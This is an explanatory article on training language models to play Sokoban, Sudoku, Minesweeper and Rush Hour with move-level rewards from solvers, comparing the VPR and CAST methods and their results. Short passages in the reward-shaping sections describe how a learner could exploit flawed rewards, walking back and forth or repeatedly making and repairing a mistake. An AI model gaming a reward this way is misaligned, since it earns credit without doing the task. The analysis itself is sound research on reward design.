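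Random moves alone would give the wrong answer in the position above. Averaged over every random continuation, a corner scores +0.17 for O and an edge +0.10, because an X player moving at random blocks the diagonal on the next move only one time in five. As the search tree grows, more of the simulations include the block and the estimate for the corner falls towards −1, so a search that stops too early would reward the losing move.

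The first version's Monte Carlo oracle accepts whichever move has the highest estimated value, so it can reject other moves that are equally good. Every opening move in Tic-Tac-Toe leads to a draw under perfect play, so minimax accepts all nine. The Monte Carlo oracle tends to accept only one, because averages over a limited number of simulations are seldom exactly equal. That move is probably the center, which lies on four winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge on two. A model that opens in a corner then earns 0 for a sound move.

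This may not make the model play any worse, since the center is also a sound opening. Against weak players, the estimates could even be more useful than exact scores, because minimax treats all drawn moves as equal, while the averages favor moves after which the opponent is more likely to make a mistake. Some of the model's training opponents moved at random. Still, exact scores were easily available, since a computer can quickly search all of Tic-Tac-Toe. Another remedy would be to accept every move whose estimate is within a small margin of the best. Monte Carlo tree search is more useful in games too large to search completely, where some noise in the oracle is unavoidable.

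### Comparing a digit with the Sudoku solution

A Sudoku solver needs to find the solved grid, G*, only once. The first version's oracle then checks each move by looking up one cell. If the model writes digit d in row i and column j, the reward is 1 when G*[i,j] = d and 0 otherwise.

The sample puzzle in the revised version's prompt begins with these three rows:

```
4 . . | 9 5 . | 2 . 1
. . . | 3 6 . | . . .
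. 6 . | . 8 4 | 9 5 3
```

The top-middle box is missing 1, 2 and 7. Row 1 already has a 1 and a 2, so its blank in column 6 must be 7. Placing the 7 in row 3, column 4 instead would not break any rule visible in these rows, but it would leave no digit for row 1, column 6. The lookup marks that move wrong.

The formula in the text and the oracle that Yuan and colleagues describe in the notes to their published code both compare the digit with the solution. A figure caption in the first version instead describes a check against the row, column and box, which would let this 7 pass, but the caption is probably a loose description.

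The lookup also rewards lucky guesses. The correct digit for row 3, column 4 is a 1 or a 2, and the printed rows don't determine which. A model that picks one of them at random is right half the time, and when it is, the first version gives it the same reward as for deducing the 7. Deduction still gets a higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, but rewarding a correct guess also reinforces the reasoning before it, which didn't justify the digit.

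In the revised version, the oracle prefers forced cells, such as row 1, column 6, where the digits already on the board leave only one possibility. A wrong digit earns −1 even if it breaks no visible rule. A correct digit in a cell that isn't forced is then simply a legal move outside the oracle action set, which earns 0 on the revised scale. For the sample puzzle, judged by its printed rows, the two versions compare as follows:

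| Move | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in row 1, column 6 (forced) | 1 | +1 |
| Correct guess in row 3, column 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong guess in row 3, column 4 | 0 | −1 |

A random choice between the 1 and the 2 now earns −0.5 on average, so the revised reward discourages guessing much more strongly. It also teaches the model to first fill the cells whose values are certain.

This preference can leave valid deductions unrewarded. Human solvers can also fill some cells where several digits still seem possible. For example, a cell may be the only place left in its row for an 8, although a 3 would fit there too. If the oracle counts a cell as forced only when a single digit fits, a model that finds this 8 while an easier cell is available gets no reward for it. Hard puzzles can also reach a point where no cell is forced in this sense, and the oracle then needs another way to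 choose.

Checking moves against the solved grid becomes less reliable after a mistake. If a wrong 7 is already in row 3, column 4, a second 7 in row 1, column 6 can still match the solved grid, but it puts two 7s in the same box. The first version's formula would reward the second 7 if the environment still treated it as a legal move.

A puzzle with several solutions needs a different check. Suppose the last four blanks form a rectangle in two rows, two columns and two boxes, and the digits 1 and 2 fit either way round:

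```
1 2        2 1
2 1   or   1 2
```

An oracle that has stored the left-hand solution would mark a 2 in the top-left cell as wrong, although it leads to a correct grid. A solver can avoid this error by placing the digit and searching for any way to complete the grid, but it has to search again for every move. It would accept either digit in the first of the four cells, and that choice determines the other three. For a puzzle with one solution, the two checks agree as long as the board contains no mistakes, so the stored grid is a sensible shortcut for the single-solution puzzles in the first version.

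### Counting the possible minefields

In Minesweeper, the oracle must not use the true positions of the mines. If it did, it would reward moves that no player could have justified and punish reasonable moves that turned out badly. Instead, it considers every layout that agrees with the numbers on the board, and calculates for each covered cell

P(mine) = layouts with a mine in that cell ÷ all layouts that fit the board.

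This is the posterior probability, meaning the probability given the visible evidence. The formula assumes that all the remaining layouts are equally likely. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the mathematics of games, uses the same assumption when it presents the problem. The assumption holds when a program places the mines at random. It would fail if the program discarded every board that requires a guess, because some of the counted layouts could then never occur.

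Suppose a player uncovers one corner of a five-by-five board with five mines, and it shows a 1. Exactly one of the corner's three neighbors holds a mine. The other four mines can be placed among the remaining 21 cells in C(21,4) = 5,985 ways, so there are 3 × 5,985 = 17,955 possible layouts.

Each neighbor of the corner has a mine in a third of these layouts. Each of the 21 other cells has a mine in 4/21 of them, or about 19%. The oracle in the first version accepts any cell with the lowest risk, even if that risk isn't zero, so it rewards opening any of those 21 cells. It also accepts a flag on a cell that must contain a mine, but this board has no such cell yet. Once more numbers are showing, the lowest risk is often zero, and the oracle then rewards moves that can be deduced from the board.

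The oracle scores each move only by its risk, not by how much the player would learn from it. All 21 distant cells carry the same risk, so opening any of them earns the same reward, but some are likely to reveal more than others. If the opposite corner is safe, it shows a 0 about 49% of the time, and a 0 means that all three of its neighbors are safe. The center cell has eight neighbors and shows a 0 only about 10% of the time.

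A riskier move can be the better one, as on a smaller board with a single row of six cells and two mines. Cell 2 is open and shows a 1, so one mine must be in cell 1 or 3 and the other in cell 4, 5 or 6, which makes six equally likely layouts. For each cell the player could open next, the table gives the risk of hitting a mine and the chance of winning with perfect play afterwards.

| Cell opened next | Risk of a mine | Chance of winning | Accepted by the oracle |
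|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | no |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | no |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | yes |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | yes |

Cell 5 is safe in four of the six layouts, but opening it gives the player no useful number. If it is safe, the second mine must be in cell 4 or cell 6, so it always shows a 1. The player then faces an even guess and wins in only two of the six layouts. Cell 3 is safe in just three layouts, but the player can tell from its number whether cell 4 is safe, and if it is, the number in cell 4 settles the rest. The player therefore wins in all three. Yet the oracle rewards cell 5 and gives nothing for cell 3. Cells 4 and 6 do as well as cell 3, so a player could follow the oracle without lowering its chance of winning by choosing one of them, but the reward gives it no reason to prefer them to cell 5.

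Researchers who write Minesweeper programs have long known about this weakness. *Combining Myopic Optimization and Tree Search* describes the general method of optimizing one step at a time with the information at hand, and concludes that it gives good results with a reasonable amount of computation but cannot be strictly optimal. Chen (2013) built a solver that tries to extract more information from each situation, and reported that it beat all existing solvers. *Optimistic Heuristics for MineSweeper* combines solvers designed for the game with tree search that looks several moves ahead. At the time, tree search was the best method known for small boards, and variants of constraint solving were the best for large ones.

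Perfect play is hard to compute in general. *Minesweeper with Limited Moves* (Gaspers, 2018) shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a player can locate all the mines with a given probability in a limited number of clicks. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. But this result is about boards of any size, so it has little bearing on a board with 25 cells. Tree search does well on small boards, so Yuan and colleagues could probably have built an oracle that looks further ahead. Their simpler one still won 78.6% of its games in the revised version, so a model that wins almost none can learn a lot from it.

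### Finding the shortest Sokoban solutions

Sokoban has no opponent and no hidden information, so an oracle can search for the shortest solution. The revised version uses breadth-first search. A position is the player's cell together with the cells of all the boxes. The program lists every position the player can reach in one move, then every new position reachable in two, and so on, until it finds one with all the boxes on targets. Because it checks positions in order of the number of moves needed to reach them, no solution is shorter than the first one it finds.

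There may be several shortest solutions. In this room, P is the player, X a box, O a target, # a wall and a dot empty floor:

```
#######
#.....#
#..XO.#
#P....#
#######
```

The player has to stand to the left of the box and push it right. They can get there by moving up and then right, or right and then up. Either way, the third move pushes the box onto the target. If the oracle returned only the first solution it found, it would wrongly reject one of these two openings. To find all the good first moves, a program can measure the distance to a solution after each move and keep the moves that reduce that distance by one. In this room, the oracle action set is up and right.

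This test is stricter than winning requires. The first step of a two-move detour earns 0, although the model would still finish well within the 36 moves allowed. Pushing a box into a corner where it can never move again is also a legal move outside the set, so it too earns 0 on the revised scale. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless detour from a push that loses the puzzle. Once a box is stuck, no move leads to a solution, so the search can't supply a useful one.

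### Measuring the distance to a win

Wang and colleagues use their solvers to grade moves by how much they help or hurt. For each position s, the solver calculates the cost-to-go N(s), the amount of work still needed to win. In Sokoban and Rush Hour, this is the smallest number of moves that solves the board. The solver's score for a move is the cost before the move minus the cost after it:

N(s_t) − N(s_{t+1})

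Here s_t is the position before the move and s_{t+1} the position after it. In these two games, a move along a shortest solution scores +1, a move that brings the player no closer to a solution scores 0, and one that takes the player further away scores below zero. N is infinite for an unsolvable position, and a training program can't use an infinite value, so a move into one scores −N(s_t), as if the player had lost all the steps that remained to a win. Wang and colleagues later compress very large scores and add the result to an ordinary reward for winning.

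Suppose the player in the room above moves right twice and then up. The second move takes them past the square they should push from, and the third pushes the box against the top wall. The box can then only slide along that wall, so it can never reach the target, which is in another row.

| Move | Moves needed to win | CAST score | Revised VPR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3, then 2 | +1 | +1 |
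| Right | 2, then 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Up | 3, then no solution | −3 | 0 |

The last move gets the worst CAST score. But the penalty for making the puzzle impossible grows with the player's distance from winning. A player who does this 30 moves from the end scores −30, while one who does it when a single push would have won scores only −1, the same as for a step in the wrong direction. The second player gets the smaller penalty despite being much closer to winning. The separate reward for winning makes up for some of this, because neither player receives it.

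The two methods also treat illegal moves differently. Bumping into a wall leaves the board unchanged, so N stays the same and the CAST formula gives 0, which is better than the −1 for a step in the wrong direction. The revised version of VPR reverses this, giving −1 for the illegal move and 0 for the wrong step. The illegal move should get the larger penalty if the reward is meant to teach the format of a reply, but there is less reason for this if it is meant to teach planning, since an illegal move wastes one turn and a wrong step usually wastes two.

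Walking back and forth adds nothing to the total CAST score, because a step away lowers it by 1 and the step back raises it by 1. Under the revised VPR scale, the step away earns 0 and the step back earns +1, so a model could in principle collect rewards by walking back and forth. But Yuan and colleagues credit each move only with its own reward, so the model gains nothing from setting up an easy move for the next turn. The scale would be seriously flawed if training maximized the sum of the rewards.

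The accuracy of the cost-to-go depends on the solver. For Sokoban, Wang and colleagues use A* search, which first explores the positions with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The estimate is based on the pairing of boxes with targets that requires the least movement. If it is never too high, A* finds a shortest solution while usually examining far fewer positions than breadth-first search. Wang and colleagues call the method weighted A* in the main text, which typically gives up this guarantee for speed, but their appendix describes an ordinary A* search that returns the shortest solution within a search limit. If the program uses weighted A*, some values of N could be too high, and a good move might occasionally score 0.

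For Rush Hour, the program builds a table of distances for each board by searching backwards from all the solved positions and recording the distance of each position it reaches. It can then find N with a single lookup. If a board has too many positions for the table, the program instead runs a search with a limit on its work. Sliding a car any number of squares counts as one move.

### Does the CAST Minesweeper score use the hidden mines?

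To compute the cost of a Minesweeper position, the program lets a solver play the rest of the game from there, using deduction and mine probabilities without looking under the cells. The cost is the number of cells the solver opens before it wins, or infinity if it fails, for example because a guess hits a mine. This definition comes from the paper's appendix. The main text instead defines the cost as the smallest number of cells the player must open to clear the board, but the appendix explains that no such number exists for a player who can't see the mines.

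Whether a guess hits a mine depends on the true layout. Suppose two covered cells remain, one contains a mine, the numbers fit either position, and the solver always tries the left cell first. If the mine is on the right, the solver wins with one more move and the cost is 1. If the mine is on the left, the solver loses and the cost is infinite. The player sees the same board in both cases.

The score can therefore reward or punish luck. In the second case, a model that opens the right cell wins from a position the solver had counted as lost. The formula then gives infinity minus zero, so the program needs a special rule for this case. A sound move earlier in the game may also change which cell the solver guesses several turns later, and if the new guess hits a mine, the model receives the penalty for ruining the board. Conversely, if the model opens a cell that clears a large area that the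 solver would have cleared step by step, the cost can drop by more than one.

The luck mainly adds noise to the score. The model never sees the layout and can't learn to exploit it on new boards, so most of the luck should average out over many games. Averaging works poorly within one group of attempts, however, because all eight attempts at a board have the same mines in the same places. The posterior probabilities that Yuan and colleagues use avoid this problem, since a given board and move always receive the same reward, but they concern only the next cell, while the CAST score reflects how the whole game might go. The ideal measure would be the change in the probability of winning, averaged over all the layouts that fit the board, but this takes much more computation.

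### When no exact solver exists

For most tasks, no program can compute the distance to success. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the Rush Hour solver with a value network, a small neural network that estimates how good a position is, and trained it without the solver's distances. It first learned by playing 8,000 training boards, with a reward of 1 for solving a board and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. In two further rounds, they trained it to agree with its own predictions one move ahead. In the second, they also lowered the value of a position by 0.05 for each occupied cell between the red car and the exit.

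The value network's estimate of a position's value, multiplied by −2, replaces N(s), and the rest of the method stays the same. This makes an oracle possible wherever a program can play many practice games. Its errors will be harder to recognize than a solver's, because the network returns a number even for positions it has badly misjudged, whereas a solver that runs out of time can report that it found no answer. The paper's revised version also uses a stronger language model as an oracle for customer-service tasks.

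### The computing cost

Yuan and colleagues timed the oracles in the revised version on an ordinary processor, excluding the time spent generating text and updating the model.

| Game | Oracle | Time per move | Estimated time per training update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Breadth-first search | 98.0 ms | 1.13 s |
| Sudoku | Constraint solver | 0.065 ms | 2.41 ms |
| Minesweeper | Exact posterior | 0.458 ms | 2.05 ms |

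Scoring a move takes about 1,500 times as long in Sokoban as in Sudoku, because the Sokoban program has to search for a new solution from each position. Sudoku takes less time per move than Minesweeper but slightly more per update, probably because Sudoku games last longer. In all three games, scoring probably takes little time compared with the rest of training, since an average training step in the CAST experiments on Sokoban took 190 seconds.

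The boards are small, however, and the computation needed for exact search rises steeply with size. A six-by-six Sokoban room with walls around the outside has at most 16 free cells, so two boxes and a player can be arranged in at most 120 × 14 = 1,680 ways. In a seven-by-seven room with three boxes, like the harder boards in the CAST experiments, the maximum is 50,600. With ten boxes and 100 free cells, the number exceeds a quadrillion. A good search program can skip most of these positions, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest solution after every move.

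## How checked moves train a model, and what it gains inside the games

### How much a single reward can teach

In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues use a simplified game to estimate what a model loses when its only reward comes at the end. The game has T moves, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it wins only if all of them are right. The strength of the training signal is then

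- T p^T (1 − p) with an outcome reward;
- T p (1 − p) with a move-level reward.

Both formulas follow from how fast the expected reward rises as the model improves. If we measure the model's skill by the log-odds of a right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), then p rises with skill at the rate p(1 − p). The expected outcome reward is the chance of winning, p^T, so it rises at the rate T p^(T−1) × p(1 − p). If every right move earns 1, the expected total is T p, which rises at the rate T × p(1 − p).

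For 40 moves at p = 0.95, the signals are about 0.26 and 1.9. The outcome signal is smaller because a move can decide the result only if the other 39 moves are all right, which happens 13.5% of the time. The gap depends heavily on how good the model already is:

| Chance that a move is right | Chance of winning | Outcome signal | Move-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.001 | 6.4 |
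| 90% | 1.5% | 0.06 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 12.9% | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 66.9% | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The model assumes that all moves are equally hard and independent, that the player can never recover from a mistake, that luck plays no part, and that the checker's right moves are exactly the ones that win. Sudoku comes close to meeting these assumptions, but in Sokoban a player can take a detour and still win, and in Minesweeper a player can lose without making a mistake. The formulas also describe an average over infinitely many games, while a real update uses a few hundred, so random variation matters. The revised version of the paper leaves this model out.

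GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, notes that such uniform groups are common even when the reward program makes no errors. With eight attempts per puzzle, a model that wins 12.9% of its games fails all eight about a third of the time, and one that wins 1.5% fails all eight 89% of the time.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of game length in *Agentic ESOpt*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model than the one Yuan and colleagues used, on Sudokus with 5, 10 or 15 blanks, and rewarded only complete solutions. For each length, they used 32 training puzzles and 32 test puzzles.

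| Success rate | 5 blanks | 10 blanks | 15 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how promising each position is, and uses those estimates to assign credit to moves. Zheng and colleagues say PPO collapsed at 15 blanks because the critic could not learn reliable estimates from so few rewards. Evolution strategies do not assign credit to individual moves. The program makes slightly altered copies of the whole model, has each copy play, and shifts the model's parameters towards the copies that scored best. Zheng and colleagues argue that this helps in long games because the randomness of a GRPO or PPO update grows in proportion to the number of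 moves.

The success rates of both GRPO and the untrained model fall as the puzzles get longer. If each blank takes one right move, the untrained model errs on about 9%, 11% and 14% of its moves at the three lengths. GRPO lowers this to about 3%, 4% and 6%, removing roughly 60% of the errors at every length. These estimates are rough because the agent can waste moves without losing, but they suggest that an outcome reward can still work over 15 moves if the model already wins one game in ten. The results also depend on how randomly the model chooses its words during training. At 15 blanks, GRPO reached only 30.2% when that setting alone was changed.

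### Comparing moves from different games

Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR), the method of Yuan and colleagues, gives each move its own reward, but the training program still needs something to compare that reward with. In the first version, each update uses 128 different games, and the program compares moves made at the same turn. Suppose the model makes a correct tenth move in 96 of the 128 games. The average reward at that turn is 0.75 and the spread is 0.433, so

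- each correct move gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about +0.58;
- each wrong move gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73.

These numbers are called advantages. The update applies a move's advantage to the model's entire response, so it reinforces or discourages the reasoning along with the move. It gives a move no credit for what happens later in the game, so an early move that makes the rest of the puzzle easier earns nothing extra unless the oracle already ranks it higher.

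The 128 positions at a given turn can differ greatly in difficulty, yet filling an obvious cell earns the same +0.58 as making a hard deduction. Comparing moves across these positions adds noise, but it doesn't push the model in a wrong direction on average. If every possible response to an easy position got +0.58, the pushes would cancel out, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. But each game supplies only one response per position, so the update reinforces whatever reasoning the model happened to write there.

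### Four candidate moves at every position

The revised version removes this source of noise by comparing responses to the same position. At each turn the model writes four responses, and the oracle scores the move in each. The program subtracts the group's average from each score. If the four moves score +1, +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25 and the results are +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The program then rescales the results across the batch and drops any group whose scores are all equal.

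These comparisons are relative, so training can reinforce a bad move when the other responses score even lower. Suppose two of the four responses in a Sokoban game are unreadable and the other two permanently trap a box in a corner. The unreadable responses score −1 and the bad pushes score 0. The average is −0.5, so each bad push gets +0.5 and becomes more likely. This should matter mainly early in training, while the model still makes many formatting errors.

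The program plays the highest-scoring of the four moves, breaking ties at random, and repeats the procedure at the next position. All four responses train the model, but the oracle's scores determine which one continues the game. If the model finds an accepted move 80% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts is acceptable 99.84% of the time, and the program gets through 40 turns without a mistake in 94% of games. Playing alone, with one attempt per turn, the model would do this about once in 7,500 games. Choosing moves this way therefore gives a weak model practice on late positions that it would almost never reach by itself.

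At test time the model gets one attempt per turn and no oracle, so its mistakes leave it in positions it rarely saw in training. This matters little in Sudoku, where a wrong digit has usually lost the game already, but practice at recovering would be useful in Sokoban, where a player can often recover from a wrong step. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that more candidates would strengthen the guidance but also widen this mismatch between training and testing, and they describe four as a compromise.

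As the model improves, it learns from fewer groups. If it finds an accepted move 95% of the time and otherwise makes a legal but inferior one, all four scores are equal in about 81% of groups, so it learns nothing from them. The remaining groups come from positions where it still makes mistakes, which concentrates the training on those positions.

### Adding a solver's score to the final result

In the CAST method, Wang, Zhang and colleagues keep the outcome reward and add a smaller correction for each move. The solver's score for a move is the drop in the amount of work left to win, so a step along a shortest solution scores +1. The advantage of a move is

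outcome advantage + 0.1 × asinh(solver score) / RMS.

The outcome advantage comes from comparing eight plays of the same board, as in GRPO. The function asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)) compresses large scores. It turns +1 into 0.88, −3 into −1.82 and −30 into −4.09, so one very bad move can't dominate an update. RMS is the root mean square of the compressed scores in the batch, a measure of their typical size. Dividing by it puts different games on the same scale. The program does not subtract the average, so a score of zero still means the move made no progress.

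Suppose the model wins two of eight plays and the RMS is 0.9. Each winning play then has an outcome advantage of +1.73, and each losing play has one of −0.58. The table shows the final advantage of three kinds of move. Its last column gives the values for a board where all eight plays failed.

| Move | In a won play | In a lost play | If all eight plays failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step closer to a solution | +1.83 | −0.48 | +0.10 |
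| One step further away | +1.63 | −0.68 | −0.10 |
| Push that makes the board unsolvable, 30 moves from a win | cannot occur | −1.03 | −0.45 |

A good move in a lost play still becomes less likely because the solver's score is too small to outweigh the result, but its probability falls less than a bad move's. When all eight plays fail, the outcome advantage is zero, so the solver's score is the only signal.

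This probably explains much of the benefit, because at the start of training the model often fails every play of a board. If all boards were equally hard, the untrained model would fail all eight plays on 92% of Rush Hour boards, 69% of Minesweeper boards and 1% of Sokoban boards. CAST's lead over DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, is also largest on Rush Hour, at 32 percentage points, followed by Minesweeper at 15 and Sokoban at 5.

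Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried several weights on Sokoban, and 0.1 worked best. Training with a much smaller weight resembled ordinary outcome training, while a larger one made success on boards held out for monitoring rise quickly at first and later fall. Removing the RMS step from the scaling made progress stall late in training, and removing the asinh compression did more harm.

### How close this comes to copying the solver

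Both methods reward the model for choosing the moves a solver prefers, which raises the question of how they differ from teaching it to copy the solver. Yuan and colleagues answer part of it with a short proof. They assume a fixed set of positions and a reward of 1 for accepted moves and 0 for all others. The expected update is then

the average of reward × (direction that makes this move more likely).

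Wrong moves get a reward of zero and contribute nothing to the update, so the update only makes accepted moves more likely. Collecting the model's own moves, keeping those the oracle accepted and training the model to copy them would push it in the same direction. Subtracting an average reward from each move's reward changes how much the update varies randomly, but not its expected direction.

The match holds only for a single small step. The full method also changes which positions the model sees, limits the size of each update and, in the revised version, penalizes illegal moves. It differs from copying a file of solver games because its positions come from play in which the model proposes the moves. DAgger, an older imitation method, also uses an expert's moves for positions the learner reaches. But DAgger trains the learner on those moves, while VPR only scores the moves the model proposes.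 If none of the model's four candidates is acceptable, the model isn't shown the move the oracle would have played.

The solver also supplies no reasoning, so the model has to find its own. Rewarding moves, like rewarding outcomes, encourages good reasoning only indirectly. In the RAGEN experiments, which rewarded whole episodes, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning on Sokoban shrank from 307 tokens (word fragments) to about 90 over 200 updates, and that some incoherent reasoning earned high rewards. Checking each move at least makes it harder to earn a reward by luck after several bad moves.

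Wang, Zhang and colleagues give a more ambitious proof for CAST. They treat the solver as a player that usually picks the best move and picks worse ones with a probability that falls exponentially with how much worse they are. Under this assumption, the solver's score for a move equals the logarithm of the probability that the solver would choose it, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Training on the scores then aims both to win more games and to bring the model's choices closer to the solver's, which researchers call distillation. Distillation normally requires the teacher's probabilities for every possible word, which a game solver doesn't have.

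Some steps of the proof are approximate. Taken literally, its formula gives every best move a probability of 1, which is impossible if two moves tie. This error is harmless, because the correction depends only on the position and cancels out of the average update. The theorem also assumes that scores stay close to the value for a best move, which matters more, because a step in the wrong direction already differs from that value by two, outside the assumed range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues allow for this in a corollary, in which the pull towards the solver varies from move to move. The theorem therefore describes well what CAST encourages, but it doesn't describe each update exactly.

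In principle, the outcome reward allows a CAST model to surpass its solver by departing from the solver's choices when that wins more games. The revised version of VPR has no extra reward for winning, so it lacks this way to surpass its oracle. This doesn't yet limit its models in Minesweeper, where they win less than half as many games as the oracle.

Both papers show that a solver's knowledge is valuable for training a model, but neither shows whether reinforcement learning works better than copying the solver directly. Yuan and colleagues state that they did not compare their method with imitating the oracle, and the trained baselines in the CAST experiments all use reinforcement learning too.

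### Why the guarantee for reward shaping does not simply apply

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is an old practice called reward shaping, and it can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) present a form of shaping that avoids such failures. They assign each position a number, called its potential, and reward each move with the change in potential. Adding this reward never changes which way of playing is best. They also prove that, without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best way of playing unchanged.

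The solver's score in CAST looks like a reward of this kind, with the potential equal to minus the number of moves left. From a position three moves from a win, the scores on any winning route add up to 3, however many detours the player takes. Reinforcement learning usually credits a move with all the rewards that follow it, so the shaping rewards would add the same total to every winning route and favor none of them.

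CAST credits each move only with its own score. A detour gets −1, and later moves don't offset it, so the scores do change what the model prefers. Even if the program added up the scores, the compression would break the guarantee. Suppose one bad push adds five moves to the solution and the player then repairs the damage in five steps. The raw scores, −5 and five times +1, cancel out. After compression they become −2.31 and five times +0.88, for a net gain of about 2.1. A learner that maximized the total could raise it by repeatedly making and repairing the mistake.

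Wang, Zhang and colleagues invoke the theorem in their appendix, but for a related reward that equals −1 for every move in these games. When rewards are added up over a solution, this favors short solutions. If each move received only its own reward, a constant −1 would not distinguish good moves from bad, so the theorem does not justify the update that CAST actually uses. Yuan and colleagues, whose rewards do not come from a potential, state that they do not claim their method preserves the best policy in general.

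The missing guarantee matters little where the solver is exact. In Sokoban and Rush Hour, a player who always takes a step along a shortest solution wins every solvable board within the move limit. But in Minesweeper, the VPR oracle's lowest-risk cell is occasionally not the best one to open, and training can then teach the model to prefer the worse move.

### What VPR gained in its two versions

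In the first version, Yuan and colleagues compare VPR with training on outcome rewards.

| Success rate, first version | Untrained | Outcome reward | VPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 3.91% | 48.43% | 56.25% |
| Minesweeper | 0.78% | 3.91% | 10.39% |

Outcome rewards alone raised Sudoku success more than tenfold, even though each puzzle had 40 blanks. This doesn't contradict the simplified model, because a model that wins 3.91% of its games already has some successes to learn from, but it shows that a model can still learn a lot from sparse rewards. VPR's lead of about eight points in Sudoku is modest, since chance alone typically produces differences of about four points with some 300 test games per method. Its lead in Minesweeper is smaller in points but clearer, at about three times the typical chance difference in that game.

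The revised version reports larger leads. It includes VinePPO as well as GRPO. VinePPO estimates the value of a position by having the model finish the game from there several times (three here). The figures are success rates over five test runs of 100 games each.

| Success rate, revised version | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
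| VinePPO | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| VPR | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Oracle playing alone | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

GRPO raised the model's Sudoku success rate from a measured zero to 29.0%. The model must have won occasionally for GRPO to improve it, and zero wins in 500 test games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. GRPO plays 256 games per update, so even a much lower rate would soon produce a first win. VinePPO did not make a similar gain because, when a model almost never wins, the three continuations played from a position nearly always fail, and every position then looks equally bad.

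The gap in Sudoku success rates, 29.0% for the GRPO model and 80.6% for the VPR model, corresponds to a small difference in accuracy per move. If all 40 moves were equally hard, the GRPO model would get about 97% of them right and the VPR model about 99.5%. But some moves are probably harder than others. The completion rates, 39.03% for GRPO and 84.22% for VPR, imply that in the games they failed, both models had correctly filled only 14% to 19% of the blanks on average. Most failures therefore seem to start early, when the board has the fewest clues.

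In Minesweeper, VPR raised the share of safe cells uncovered from 71.04% to 85.76%, while GRPO reached 73.49%. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the model trained on outcomes proposes opening a random cell, while the VPR model combines the neighboring numbers to find a safe one. The example is consistent with the completion rates, but one board isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

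The comparison does not equalize computation. VPR starts 64 games per update with four candidates at every turn, and GRPO plays 32 boards eight times each, so both generate 256 responses for the first move. If every game lasted 40 turns, both would generate 10,240 responses in total. But VPR steers its games towards solutions, while a GRPO game may end early or run to the move limit, so the lengths differ and VPR could have used more or less computation than GRPO. VPR also used twice as many different boards per update.

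In a smaller experiment on Sokoban, VPR solved 22.6% of boards with move-level rewards but without the steering or the comparisons within each position, and 28.4% with both added. The move-level reward thus seems to account for most of the lead over GRPO's 12.2% in that game, although the runs also differ in other ways. Yuan and colleagues did not test the steering and the comparisons separately.

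VPR's Sudoku lead grew from 8 points in the first version of the paper to 52 in the revised one, but that growth shouldn't all be credited to the new algorithm. The outcome-trained and untrained models both did much worse in the revised version, so the environment or the puzzles had become harder, which leaves more room for a move-level reward to help. The margins of error in the revised paper describe repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would change if Yuan and colleagues trained each model again from the start.

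### Results on harder boards

Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training of each model, and their figures for CAST and its rivals are averages over three runs. They trained separate models for Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, using 16 boards and eight plays of each board per update. Each test used 200 new boards, with four plays per board. In each pair of figures below, the first is for boards at the trained difficulty and the second is for harder boards.

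| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Rush Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.3% / 16.8% | 4.5% / 0.4% | 1.1% / 0.5% |
| GRPO | 71.3% / 30.5% | 9.7% / 0.5% | 53.8% / 26.7% |
| GSPO | 72.6% / 28.3% | 28.2% / 5.0% | 24.8% / 11.5% |
| DAPO | 71.9% / 31.3% | 29.8% / 7.3% | 32.5% / 17.4% |
| GiGPO | 70.6% / 29.6% | 13.7% / 1.4% | 51.9% / 31.3% |
| CAST | 77.0% / 34.8% | 44.7% / 11.0% | 64.7% / 39.5% |

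GSPO and DAPO are variants of GRPO that also use only the final result. GiGPO compares the moves made from positions that recur in several plays of the same board, so it assigns some credit to individual moves without a solver.

CAST did best in every column. The most direct comparison is with DAPO, because CAST is DAPO with the solver's score added. Adding that score raised average success across the games from 44.7% to 62.1% at the trained difficulty and from 18.7% to 28.4% on harder boards. CAST also reached DAPO's best monitored score in 120 to 200 updates, while DAPO needed 200 to 400.

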